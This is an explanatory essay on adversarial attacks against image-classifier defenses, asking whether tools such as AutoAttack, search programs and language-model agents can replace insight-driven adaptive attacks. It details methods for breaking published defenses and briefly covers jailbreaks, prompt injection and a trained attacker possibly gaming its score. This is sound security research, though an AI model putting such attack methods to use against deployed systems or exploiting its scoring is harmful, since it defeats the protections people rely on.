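# Can automated attacks replace insight-driven adaptive attacks on adversarial defenses?

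## What an adaptive attack is and what automating it would mean

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. A defense is anything built to prevent this, such as a different way of training the model, a filter in front of it, or a second model that looks for tampering. An adaptive attack is one that someone designs against a particular defense after studying how it works. Researchers now treat adaptive attacks as the proper test of a defense, and specialists have mostly built them by hand. Whether programs could build them instead depends on what that work involves.

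Much of the research has used small images. CIFAR-10, a standard collection, holds 60,000 colour pictures of ten kinds of object, each 32 pixels wide and 32 high. A computer represents each picture as 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, one for each of three colours at each pixel. If an attacker changes each number in a picture of a truck by at most 8, a person still sees a truck, but an ordinary network that classified the original correctly can easily misclassify the altered version. Researchers write this limit as 8/255 because they usually rescale colour values to run from 0 to 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe it as a budget for each pixel, with no cap on how many pixels the attacker may alter.

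The limit is one part of the threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. Most defenses of this kind are claimed to withstand attacks in the white-box setting, where the attacker has the model's weights and code and can compute its gradients (the direction in which the output moves as each input number changes). Computing time is usually left out of the threat model on purpose. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that if an attack on one defense takes a second and an equally successful attack on another takes ten, the second defense is no more robust.

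Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Researchers can't measure it directly because each image has too many permitted variants to check. With 17 possible values for most of its 3,072 numbers, the truck image alone has roughly 10^3780. They instead run an attack and report the share of images that the model still classifies correctly, which overstates robust accuracy if the attack is weak.

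The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For a per-pixel limit, one step of it is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current image, $y$ is the correct label, and $L$ is the attack objective, or loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The attack keeps only that direction and moves every value by a small amount $\alpha$. Then $\Pi$ pulls any value more than 8/255 from the original back to that limit, and the attack repeats these steps. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is an older, cruder attack that takes only one large step.

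Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard attack, and their results also show how much a network's measured accuracy depends on the attack used. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. The same network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps.

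### Gradient masking and two repairs

PGD needs gradients that lead it toward adversarial examples. Gradient masking occurs when a defense's gradients are useless to the attacker even though adversarial examples still exist. The attack stalls, so the measured robust accuracy is high, but the model is as vulnerable as before.

A change of scale alone can make a gradient-based attack fail. A network computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves every decision the same, but it pushes the probability of the top class so close to 1 that the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 model with this problem. PGD had almost no effect on it until they divided the scores by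 a constant. Defensive distillation, a 2016 defense, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5% for the same reason. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, shrank the scores again, made two other minor changes to a standard attack, and fooled the defended network on 96.4% of images of handwritten digits.

Other defenses contain a step that has no usable gradient. For example, a defense might first clean the image with some function $g$, such as JPEG compression, and then classify the result with a network $f$. Compression involves rounding, and the gradient of a rounding step is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to get around this. The attacker runs the whole defense unchanged on the forward pass, which produces the output, but replaces $g$ with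 a smooth stand-in on the backward pass, which computes the gradient. Since the cleaned image looks much like the original, the stand-in can often be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but the error turns out to matter little over many steps. Using the stand-in on the forward pass as well works far worse, or not at all.

Their attack on thermometer encoding is a good example. This defense replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that on a ten-level scale 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The designers had built their own attack for this format, and a network that combined the encoding with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy against it. Replacing the encoding's step function with a smooth ramp on the backward pass cut accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone.

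Randomness calls for a different repair. If a defense resizes and pads each image at random before classifying it, a gradient computed for one random draw says little about the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages over many draws:

$$\bar g(x) = \frac{\nabla_x f_{r_1}(x) + \nabla_x f_{r_2}(x) + \dots + \nabla_x f_{r_n}(x)}{n}$$

Here $r_1$ to $r_n$ are separate random draws, $f_{r_1}$ is the classifier that the first draw produces, and $\bar g$ is the averaged gradient that the attack follows. The designers of one resize-and-pad defense had dismissed an attack over a large set of random choices as computationally impossible, and the defense kept 32.8% accuracy against their strongest attack. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradients and reduced the accuracy to zero.

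### How adaptive attacks became the standard

In each of these cases the designers had tested their defense, but the test was weak. Early papers mostly reported that existing attacks failed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten published methods for detecting adversarial images and evaded all of them. Six were much less effective than believed even against a strong general attack by someone unaware of the detector. To evade all ten, they wrote a new objective for each detector. A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven depended on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially. The two defenses they could not break were both forms of adversarial training.

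Their definition of an adaptive attack has held up well. The attacker builds the attack after the defense is completely specified, uses everything known about that defense, and is restricted only by the threat model. If the designers then patch the defense, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive, and somebody has to attack the new version.

Researchers working on language models have partly unlearned this lesson. Attacks on these models are either jailbreaks, which make a model produce forbidden output, or prompt injections, which hide instructions in data to make the model act against its user. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), researchers test most defenses against these attacks with either a fixed list of old malicious prompts or a generic attack program given little computing power, so evaluation is worse than it was in image research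 a decade earlier.

### Five steps

An adaptive attack divides fairly naturally into five steps: understanding the defense, choosing an attack objective, making that objective optimizable, optimizing it, and verifying the result. One of the ten detectors provides a short example of all five.

The defense was a second network, trained to tell adversarial images from natural ones, placed beside an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits. *Understanding* it means seeing that an attack has to fool two networks at once. For an *objective*, Carlini and Wagner merged the two into one imaginary classifier with an extra class, "adversarial", and gave that class the score

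$$(Z_D(x) + 1)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j$$

where $Z_F(x)_j$ is the classifier's raw score for class $j$ and $Z_D(x)$ is the detector's output, positive when it flags the image. A flagged image puts the extra class on top. For an image that passes, one of the ordinary classes wins. An attack that drives the merged classifier to a chosen wrong digit has therefore beaten both networks. They picked this formula over more obvious ones to make it *optimizable*: it is nearly linear in the scores, so its value does not swing over several orders of magnitude and throw the search off. *Optimizing* it took an existing gradient attack with no changes. To *verify*, they counted. The attack succeeded on every image, with about 10% more distortion than the unprotected network required.

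Verification is that easy only when the attack works. After a failure, the attacker has to decide whether the defense is strong or the attack is broken. Athalye and colleagues list symptoms of a broken attack: a single-step attack beats an iterative one, an attack without access to the gradients beats one that has them, random guessing finds adversarial images that PGD missed, a larger limit on pixel changes doesn't lead to more successes, or an attack with no limit falls short of 100% success. The thermometer paper's own results showed the second symptom. Adversarial images copied from another model lowered accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack lowered it only to 80%.

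Experts disagree about which step of an adaptive attack is hardest. For Carlini and Wagner, it was finding the objective. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) say in *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark for automated attackers, that getting a usable gradient is often the most challenging step. Both can be right, because detectors and masked gradients are different obstacles. A tool can therefore be very good at one step and still fail against many defenses.

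### Four kinds of automation

All of these attacks, including PGD, already run as computer programs. They differ in how much a person decides before the program starts.

The least ambitious kind of automation is a fixed suite of attacks. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defenses. It runs the same four attacks on every model and sets the step sizes automatically. The optimization is automated, but the objectives are picked in advance.

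*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) describes a search program that builds attacks from parts that experts used to break earlier defenses: attack algorithms, objectives, and changes to the network such as BPDA or the removal of a layer. The program first looks for a version of the defended network that is easier to attack, then tries combinations of algorithms and objectives on a few images and keeps the best for larger trials. It computes each adversarial image on the altered network and checks it on the original. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a narrower search that assembles a suite of attacks from AutoAttack's components. Both programs rely on trial and error rather than an understanding of the defense. Yao and colleagues say that experts still have to invent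 new attacks.

Attackers of language models can also be trained. In one attack that Nasr and colleagues ran, a language model generates malicious prompts and receives a score for how well each one worked. Reinforcement learning then updates the model's weights so that later prompts score higher. The attack doesn't need the defended system's gradient, so masking the gradient doesn't block it. People still chose which type of attack to try on each defense and checked the successes by hand to make sure that the attacker had not merely exploited the scoring.

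The fourth kind is a language-model agent, a model that reads files, writes and runs code, and acts on the results. In *AutoAdvExBench*, the agent receives a defense's source code and 1,000 images and has to produce adversarial versions of the images. The agent is in principle responsible for all five steps, but Carlini and colleagues gave it a sequence of four tasks: get the defense to run, make it differentiable, test one gradient step, then iterate. Choosing a new objective is not among them, though the agent is free to do so. In *Claudini* (2026), the agent writes a general attack algorithm, tests it, reads the score and writes another, while the objective (force the model to output a given string) stays fixed. In terms of the five steps, this agent is close to a search program that can write its own parts.

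| Step | Fixed suite | Search over components | Trained attacker model | Agent that reads and writes code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the defense | No | Trial and error instead | Only through the scores it receives | Yes, from the code |
| Choose the objective | Set in advance | Picks from a list | People define the score | Free to, if the task allows it |
| Make it optimizable | Hardly: one attack in the suite needs no gradient | Tries known repairs | Needs no gradient | Writes the repair |
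| Optimize | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Verify | Counts successes | Checks on the original model | Automatic score, then people | Runs its own tests; an outside script grades |

All four can optimize, but they differ in the first three steps. None can reliably distinguish a strong defense from a failed attack.

### The question and three objections

Can any of these, or some combination, replace the person who studies a defense and sees how to break it?

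One objection to automating adaptive attacks is that they depend on insight. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defenses, most of which their designers had already tested with adaptive attacks, and concluded that such attacks "cannot be automated". No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. If each break depends on an observation about one particular defense, a tool that doesn't make such observations will miss some breaks, however fast it runs.

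Another risk is overfitting. Once everyone tests against the same automated attack, designers will tend to produce defenses that beat that particular attack, even unintentionally. Mądry and colleagues saw this on a small scale, within a single training run. At the larger pixel limits, networks trained only on FGSM examples learned to handle those examples but had no robustness to PGD.

The last objection applies to human attackers as well. A successful attack proves that a defense is breakable, but a failed attack gives only an upper bound on its robustness. An expert who fails can at least explain what she tried and why she expected it to work. If a program reports "92% robust", the defense may be good or may only be masking its gradients, and someone has to find out which.

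## The case that each break needs its own insight

The share of published defenses whose designers had tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to about a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. The thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke date from the period when such testing was common, but their published accuracy figures were still far too high. Tramèr and colleagues blamed a habit of reusing attacks that had worked on earlier defenses without asking how the new defense differed. In their view, no automated tool, however sophisticated, can evaluate a defense comprehensively.

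They chose defenses that had passed peer review at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the field's leading conferences, and that clearly illustrated some idea. When two defenses rested on the same idea, or looked likely to fail in the same way, they included only one. They reported on every defense they initially selected.

For each of the thirteen defenses, the researchers read the paper and then studied the source code to form hypotheses about why the defense might still be vulnerable. In most cases they then built a better objective, chose a way to optimize it, and refined both based on the results of each attempt. Papers that break defenses usually show only the attack that worked, but this one presents the hypotheses in order, including the wrong ones, so a reader can see what the insight consisted of. The designers of twelve of the defenses replied and confirmed the results.

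Six themes recur in the attacks:

| Theme | What it means in practice | Defenses (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the full defense | Include every component, such as an image-cleaning step, in the function under attack | 7 |
| Target the important parts | Find the one or two components that the defense depends on | 6 |
| Adapt the objective | Replace the usual loss with one that makes the attack simpler | 6 |
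| Keep the objective consistent | Make sure that a higher value really means a better attack | 5 |
| Change the optimizer | Run more steps, restart, or use a method that needs no gradient | 5 |
| Train against a strong attack | If the defense includes adversarial training, check that the training attack finds adversarial examples | 3 |

Mixup Inference is a simple example of the first theme. This defense blends each image with randomly chosen others and averages the network's scores over the blends. Its designers generated several adversarial images with an attack that ignored the blending, then averaged those images. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in the attack and averaged the gradients at every step. Accuracy fell from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the same network's 42.5% without the defense.

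The last theme explains an odd result with ME-Net, which deletes random pixels from an image and reconstructs them. When its designers added adversarial training, they used an attack that didn't average over the random deletions, so it was too weak for the network to learn much from it. A better attack reduced that network's accuracy to 32%, while adversarial training alone gives more than 40%.

No theme applies to more than seven of the thirteen defenses, but the attacks are all simple. Tramèr and colleagues kept them as close as they could to plain gradient descent, partly because it is easier to find out why a simple attack failed.

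### Four breaks

**k-Winners-Take-All** masks gradients on purpose. Each layer of the network keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. The version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked keeps a tenth of them. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, which makes the network's scores jump. Combined with adversarial training, the defense had a published accuracy of 50.0% on CIFAR-10.

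Tramèr and colleagues first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps instead of the designers' 40. The loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then moved an image a very small distance in a random direction and plotted the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. The plot showed flat stretches with sudden jumps between them. The gradient is accurate on a flat stretch, but it carries no information about the jumps, which are what change the network's answer.

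The insight behind the attack on k-Winners-Take-All was that an attacker needs the slope over a whole neighborhood of the image. The attack estimated this slope from 20,000 small random perturbations, much as EOT averages over random draws, although this defense has no randomness. PGD then followed the smoothed gradient for 100 steps, using about two million evaluations per image. Accuracy dropped from 50.0% to 0.16%. Adversarial training without k-Winners-Take-All keeps accuracy far higher than that, so adding the defense had made the network weaker.

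**The Odds are Odd** is a detector. It adds random noise to an image and looks at how the classifier's scores move, on the assumption that noise disturbs an adversarial image more than a clean one. For the predicted class $y$ and each other class $i$ it computes

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[z(x+\delta)_i - z(x+\delta)_y\big]}_{s_1} + \underbrace{z(x)_y - z(x)_i}_{s_2}$$

where $z(x)_i$ is the raw score of class $i$, $\delta$ is the noise, and $\mathbb{E}_{\delta}$ means the average over many draws of it. The detector rejects the image if the total is too high for any $i$. The part $s_1$ is large when noise tends to flip the prediction to class $i$, and $s_2$ is large when the classifier is very confident in $y$.

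Splitting the formula this way was the main step in the break, because it shows why the detector catches the standard attacks. PGD makes the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer, so $s_2$ is abnormally large. Another common attack, from Carlini and Wagner, looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier. This leaves the image right beside the boundary between two classes, where noise easily flips the answer, so $s_1$ is large. The designers had also tried PGD with EOT, which lowers $s_1$ but not $s_2$.

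To pass, an adversarial image needs ordinary confidence and ordinary resistance to noise. Clean images have both. Tramèr and colleagues therefore took a clean image $x^*$ from another class and altered the attacked image $x'$ until its scores matched, by minimizing

$$\lVert z(x') - z(x^*) \rVert_2^2$$

This attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images, which is 17% accuracy in the conference version's terms. Applying EOT to the new objective reduced accuracy to zero. The designers had claimed to detect 71.4% of adversarial images. They had also used EOT, but on an objective that still produced images the classifier labeled with suspiciously high confidence.

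The generative classifier is far more complex. For each class, it runs an encoder and two decoders on ten random draws and computes a score from four terms: how well the model reconstructs the image, how well it recovers the label, and two measures of how probable each draw was. A separate detector then rejects images whose class probabilities look unusual. The designers attacked the whole system at once but could not bring accuracy to zero, even with a perturbation limit of 25/255, about three times the usual one.

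Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the four terms did not all matter equally. They compared each term for the right class with the same term for the wrong classes. Only the label term differed much, so the other three had little influence on the predicted class. Running PGD on the label term alone reduced accuracy to below 5%. Although this attack was not designed to evade the detector, the detector caught only a tenth of the resulting CIFAR-10 images.

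They first tried to beat the detector by optimizing its statistic directly, which was slow and didn't work. They then made the label decoder's output match its output on a clean image of another class, as they had done with the scores in The Odds are Odd, and this reduced accuracy to 1%. Afterwards they noticed that they had overlooked a simpler attack. The CIFAR-10 version of the defense doesn't take pixels as input, only the features that a standard pretrained network extracts from them. Making those features match another image's features succeeded every time.

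**The Max-Mahalanobis defense** replaces the training loss. Each class $i$ has a fixed target vector $\mu_i$. Training pulls the network's output $g(x)$ toward the correct class's target, and the classifier predicts the class with the nearest target. Standard attacks need class scores, so the designers ran them using the negative distances to the targets as scores.

The nearest class gets a score close to 0, and the others get about −200. Gaps that wide make the gradient of the usual loss vanish, as they did in defensive distillation. Shrinking the scores, which was the main fix in that case, only lowered accuracy here from 24% to 18%.

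The classifier decides by distance, so Tramèr and colleagues attacked the distance. For each wrong class $i$ they minimized

$$L_i(x) = \lVert g(x) - \mu_i \rVert_2^2$$

and kept whichever result worked. This is the loss used in training, aimed at the wrong target. Accuracy fell below 0.5%. The paper that introduced the defense contains a good deal of theory, and the attack needed none of it.

### Objectives that reward the wrong image

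The attack in the k-Winners-Take-All evaluation had the right objective but a bad gradient. In several other evaluations, Tramèr and colleagues found a deeper fault that they call an inconsistent objective. The designers had optimized an objective that doesn't track the attack's success at all.

Suppose a detector rejects every image it scores above 1, and an attack maximizes the misclassification score minus the detector score. Candidate A has a misclassification score of 10 and a detector score of 5, so its objective is 5. Candidate B has scores of 3 and 0.5, so its objective is 2.5. A perfect optimizer picks A, which the detector rejects, even though B would have fooled both the classifier and the detector. More computing power doesn't help, because it only makes the optimizer more likely to pick A.

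The attacker could give the detector score more weight. If it counts double, A drops to 0 and B to 2, and the optimizer picks B. But suppose a candidate C, which the classifier still gets right, has a misclassification score of −1 and a detector score of 0. If the detector score counts ten times, B falls to −2 and C wins with −1, so the attack returns an image that doesn't fool the classifier. The right weight depends on the defense and can differ from one image to the next. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) reports that attacks of this type often over-optimize one goal at the expense of the other. It proposes taking each step on one goal or the other instead of adding the two together.

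Asymmetrical Adversarial Training pairs an ordinary classifier with a set of detectors, one for each class. If the classifier answers "cat", the cat detector also has to accept the image. The designers had built a sensible adaptive attack, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defense to work. They nearly missed a flaw in the attack's objective. Once the classifier was wrong, the attack raised the highest score among all the detectors for wrong classes. For example, if the classifier answers "cat" while the attack raises the truck detector's score, the objective goes up but the cat detector still rejects the image.

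Tramèr and colleagues first chose a target class, then altered the input until the classifier predicted that class, and then raised only that class's detector score. They repeated this for every wrong class and kept the best result. Accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

Researchers are still finding inconsistent objectives. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, examined a defense that gives every real class a dummy twin. Training steers adversarial images of a truck into the class "dummy truck", and the defense then reports a dummy truck as a truck. The usual attack succeeds, by its own measure, when any class outscores the right one:

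$$z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i < 0$$

The easiest way to meet this condition is to raise the score of the dummy twin, which leaves the final answer correct. With $K$ real classes, and class $y+K$ as the twin of class $y$, the attacker actually needs

$$\max(z_y, z_{y+K}) - \max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+K\}} z_i < 0$$

AutoAttack left one such defense with 58.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 4,900 steps. Yu and colleagues wrote an objective that attacks the true class and its twin together, giving more weight to whichever currently scores higher. It reduced accuracy to 32.01% in 100 steps, and a 1,000-step version reduced it to 29.52%. The new attack beat AutoAttack's final result within three steps.

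This is good evidence that the objective can matter much more than computing power. It is weaker evidence that finding the objective takes a human expert, because the corrected condition is the defense's own rule for choosing an answer, rearranged as an inequality, and anyone who reads the code for that rule can derive it.

Consistency isn't always necessary either. EMPIR, another of the thirteen defenses, takes a majority vote among three networks that store their numbers at different precisions. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and attacked the average. They knew this was inconsistent, because two networks can win the vote however much probability the third gives the right answer. They tried it anyway because it was simple, and accuracy fell to 1.5%. They took this as a reminder that their themes are not strict rules.

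### Does the conclusion follow?

The main argument in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* is that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses it studied. The premise looks right, since breaking k-Winners-Take-All took a smoother gradient, and smoothing would have done little against the detector in *The Odds are Odd*, where the problem was the attack's objective. But the conclusion also requires that no automated procedure could choose the right strategy for each defense, and the thirteen breaks don't show that. Athalye and colleagues had already recommended in 2018 that evaluators run many attacks and keep the best one for each image, which removes the need for one attack that always works.

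Tramèr and colleagues also offer an informal "no-free-lunch theorem" that for any attack, somebody can build a weak defense that stops it. This is a good reason to distrust an attack that was fixed in advance, but an automated attacker can examine the defense before deciding what to run. For any such program, somebody can probably still build a weak defense that defeats it, but the same is probably true of any particular expert, so this gives no reason to prefer people.

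"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" covers only one defense for each idea. This is sensible for a tutorial, but it means every defense in the sample is likely to need its own attack. Published defenses as a whole repeat one another more than these thirteen do, and even some of the thirteen failed in similar ways. According to the meta-review, the NeurIPS reviewers had concerns about how the defenses were chosen, but they recommended the paper.

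One reviewer asked how many of the thirteen breaks required a careful adaptive attack. By the paper's own classification, six of them involved adapting the objective. Several of the others needed only standard methods, properly applied. The clearest example is Ensemble Diversity, which trains several networks to disagree with one another about the wrong classes, because it could be broken without knowing how the ensemble worked. Its designers had run PGD for ten steps. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Three attempts per image brought it to 7%, and adding a different kind of attack brought it to zero.

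In four of the thirteen cases, including the Max-Mahalanobis defense, the designers had published no adaptive attack of their own. The inflated accuracy figure for Max-Mahalanobis shows that nobody had tried the obvious objective, but it doesn't show that the objective was hard to find.

Tramèr and colleagues also give evidence against their own conclusion. They say that the technical tools for breaking these defenses already existed, and that the problem was how people used them. One technique, matching an image's internal representation to that of another image, broke both The Odds are Odd and the generative classifier, and it had been published in 2016. They also write some of their first guesses as general rules. An attacker should look for a smooth approximation if a defense makes the network's output jump, and should suspect that the standard attack loss is no longer suitable if the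 defense changes the training loss. A program can store rules like these, and it can also make the measurements behind the four breaks, such as comparing the four terms of the generative classifier across classes.

Some of the diagnosis is already automatic. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021) define six indicators that detect when a gradient-based attack has gone wrong, and a protocol for applying the matching repairs. They tested these on more than 15 models in three application areas and describe the work as a first step toward automation. But these indicators concern failures of optimization. An attack can optimize an inconsistent objective perfectly and still return an image that the detector rejects, as candidate A shows.

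The detector called Turning a Weakness into a Strength is a harder case for automation. It accepts an image only if the network's answer is stable under noise and the image lies close to a boundary between classes. It assumes that no adversarial image meets both conditions. Its designers attacked it with a four-term objective in which two terms had no usable gradient. Tramèr and colleagues instead made an adversarial image that the network classified with very high confidence, then used binary search along the straight line back to the original to find a point that was still stable but close enough to the boundary. This reduced accuracy to below 1% with no detections.

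A program that tries combinations of known parts, like the one Yao and colleagues built, would not find this attack unless somebody had included the line search among those parts. Still, even this break may not have needed a new idea. Tramèr and colleagues mention that matching the internal representation of a clean image was another option, which they leave as an exercise for the reader.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that an attack that runs the same way on every defense will miss some breaks, but not the broader claim that finding breaks cannot be automated. AutoAttack only partly broke two defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. To find out whether a program can select the right known method, or write a new objective when no known one fits, researchers would need to build such programs and test them on defenses they have not seen.

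Carlini, who worked on the 2020 paper, later described the human role more exactly with Nasr and colleagues. They write that simple algorithms such as PGD break image defenses far more effectively than any person could by hand, and that the best method against most defenses was for a person to write and run some code. In computer security generally, they add, new attacks still come mainly from human ingenuity, except where the attacker can state the problem as a fairly simple search. On this account, a person contributes to an image attack by writing the code. For the Max-Mahalanobis defense, the crucial line of code computes the squared distance to a target vector, and the hard part is noticing that the classifier decides by distance.

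## The case that search can replace hand-made attacks

Two NeurIPS reviewers of Tramèr and colleagues' paper on thirteen defenses doubted that adaptive attacks always need a human designer. One noticed that better settings for PGD were enough to break many of the defenses, and reasoned that an automated tool should break them too. This reviewer pointed to AutoAttack, which had already been tested on at least four of the thirteen, and asked how many required a careful adaptive attack. The other asked whether the failure modes the paper identified could be turned into automated strategies, and why an attack that only queries the model, without using gradients, wouldn't evade all thirteen.

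In their response, which NeurIPS published, the researchers argued that AutoAttack's results supported their claim. AutoAttack had left k-Winners-Take-All with 19% accuracy, while their attack reduced it to zero. They also reported doing better than AutoAttack on ME-Net, Asymmetrical Adversarial Training and the generative classifier, and noted that AutoAttack applies only to standard classifiers. Five of the thirteen defenses include a detector that can reject an input, and AutoAttack isn't built to evade one. The reviewers accepted this, though the one who had asked about automated strategies still wanted more detailed suggestions for each theme.

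The published figures favor hand-made attacks less than the response suggests. To read them, it helps to know what the automated attacks do.

### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein trace many failures of PGD to its users' choices of step size and loss. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, sets the step size automatically. It starts with steps of twice the permitted change and checks progress at fixed points. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the objective, or if the best value has stopped improving at the current step size, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps and later ones are closer together, so the attack explores widely before it refines. The number of steps is the only setting left, and AutoAttack fixes it at 100.

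Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD. One uses cross-entropy, the usual loss, whose gradient vanishes when a network's scores are very far apart. The other uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed to avoid this problem, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{w - c}{h - t}$$

Here $c$ is the raw score of the correct class, $w$ is the highest score of any wrong class, and $h$ and $t$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Suppose "truck" is correct and scores 5, the next class scores 3 and the third scores 1. The loss is −2/4, or −0.5. If a defense multiplies every score by 100, the loss is −200/400, which is still −0.5. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss to target nine wrong classes in turn.

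The third attack, FAB, uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradients. It tries random changes to square patches of the image, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds, and it uses the same settings for every model and dataset.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 models without a random component, it found lower accuracy than the designers had published. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the other model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which the designers had obtained with an attack that used 180 restarts and far more computation. AutoAttack needed a small change for models with a random component, averaging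 over 20 draws as in EOT, and it then found lower accuracy than published for all of them.

A second attack often lowers the estimate of robust accuracy a little, so the size of the drops is better evidence than their number. The estimate for one CIFAR-10 defense from a 2019 conference fell from 66.9% to 26.9%, and the estimate for a defense for handwritten digits fell from 64.25% to zero. For the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, it fell only three points, from 47.0% to 44.0%.

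A reviewer suggested attacks that only query the model. Square Attack is one of these, but on one model it left accuracy 70 points higher than the best of the four attacks did. At worst, FAB trailed the best attack by 59 points and the cross-entropy attack trailed it by 89, while the DLR attack never trailed by more than 12.

### Searching for an attack

The program that Yao and colleagues built, Adaptive AutoAttack or A³, chooses a separate attack for each defense from a library with three parts.

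- **Attack algorithms.** The library holds eight, including PGD, all the algorithms in AutoAttack, and NES, which estimates gradients from random perturbations. The program can change their settings, repeat them, average over random draws, or run several in sequence.
- **Objectives.** The program chooses a loss, decides whether to aim at a particular wrong class, and computes the loss from either raw scores or probabilities. It can also try to match the scores of a clean image from another class, the technique that broke The Odds are Odd.
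- **Changes to the network.** The program can remove any layer whose input and output have the same dimensions. It can also apply BPDA with one of three stand-ins: the identity function or one of two small networks that it trains to imitate the original step.

The last option matters for thermometer encoding, which Athalye and colleagues had attacked with a smooth ramp they chose themselves. In a test with a 50-step attack, the identity function left this defense with 18.5% accuracy. The larger of the two trained stand-ins, whose shape nobody had to work out, reduced accuracy to 3.7%.

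The search starts with the network. The program tests every place where BPDA could go and then every layer it could remove, using Auto-PGD with cross-entropy as a trial attack. It keeps the version that gives the best attack on the original model.

The program then looks for an algorithm and an objective. It tries 64 candidates on 100 images, using a statistical model of the results so far to choose which settings to try next. It tests the best 16 candidates on 200 images and the best four of those on 400, then keeps the best one. It sets aside the images on which this attack succeeds and searches again for an attack on the rest. By default it stops at three attacks and allows each between 0.5 and 3 seconds per image, depending on the size of the defended model.

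Yao and colleagues compared A³ with AutoAttack on 24 models. On ten of them, A³ found adversarial examples for an extra 3.0% to 50.8% of the images. On the other 14, its attacks were about as strong as AutoAttack's and typically ran twice as fast.

The two largest gains in the headline range came from runs with a bigger budget than the default. With default settings, A³ clearly led on nine models, and its largest gain was 38.1 points. Three of the ten models each consisted of another model on the list plus an extra component, such as a random rotation of the image.

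A³ gained at most 0.08 points against the five adversarially trained models that Yao and colleagues took from the top of a public leaderboard, and every attack it found was a variation on Auto-PGD. Another search program, Composite Adversarial Attacks, improved on AutoAttack by at most one point on defenses of this kind. There may be little left to find on these models, or all the programs may lack the same component, and these figures don't show which.

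### How the results compare with hand-made attacks

The work of Croce and Hein and of Yao and colleagues allows a comparison on at least five of the thirteen defenses. The table gives each defense's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under each kind of attack. The researchers did not always use the same trained network, so small differences mean little.

| Defense | AutoAttack | Attack found by A³ | Hand-made attack |
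|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.5%, or 5.4% in a later test | 2.3% | 0.16% |
| Max-Mahalanobis | 0% | – | Below 0.5% |
| Ensemble Diversity | 0% | – | 0% |
| ME-Net | 18.2% | – | 13% to 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 26.3% | – | 32% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 6.3% | 3.1% | 0% |

For Ensemble Diversity, the hand-made attack achieved its result with half the permitted change per pixel, which is harder.

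Max-Mahalanobis is the strongest evidence against the view that each break needs its own insight. Tramèr and colleagues broke it by noticing that the classifier decides by distance. AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack left accuracy at 89.5%, but its DLR attack reduced it to zero. The DLR loss uses only differences between scores, and in this defense those are differences between squared distances. A general fix for badly scaled scores therefore broke the defense without anyone having to notice the distance rule first.

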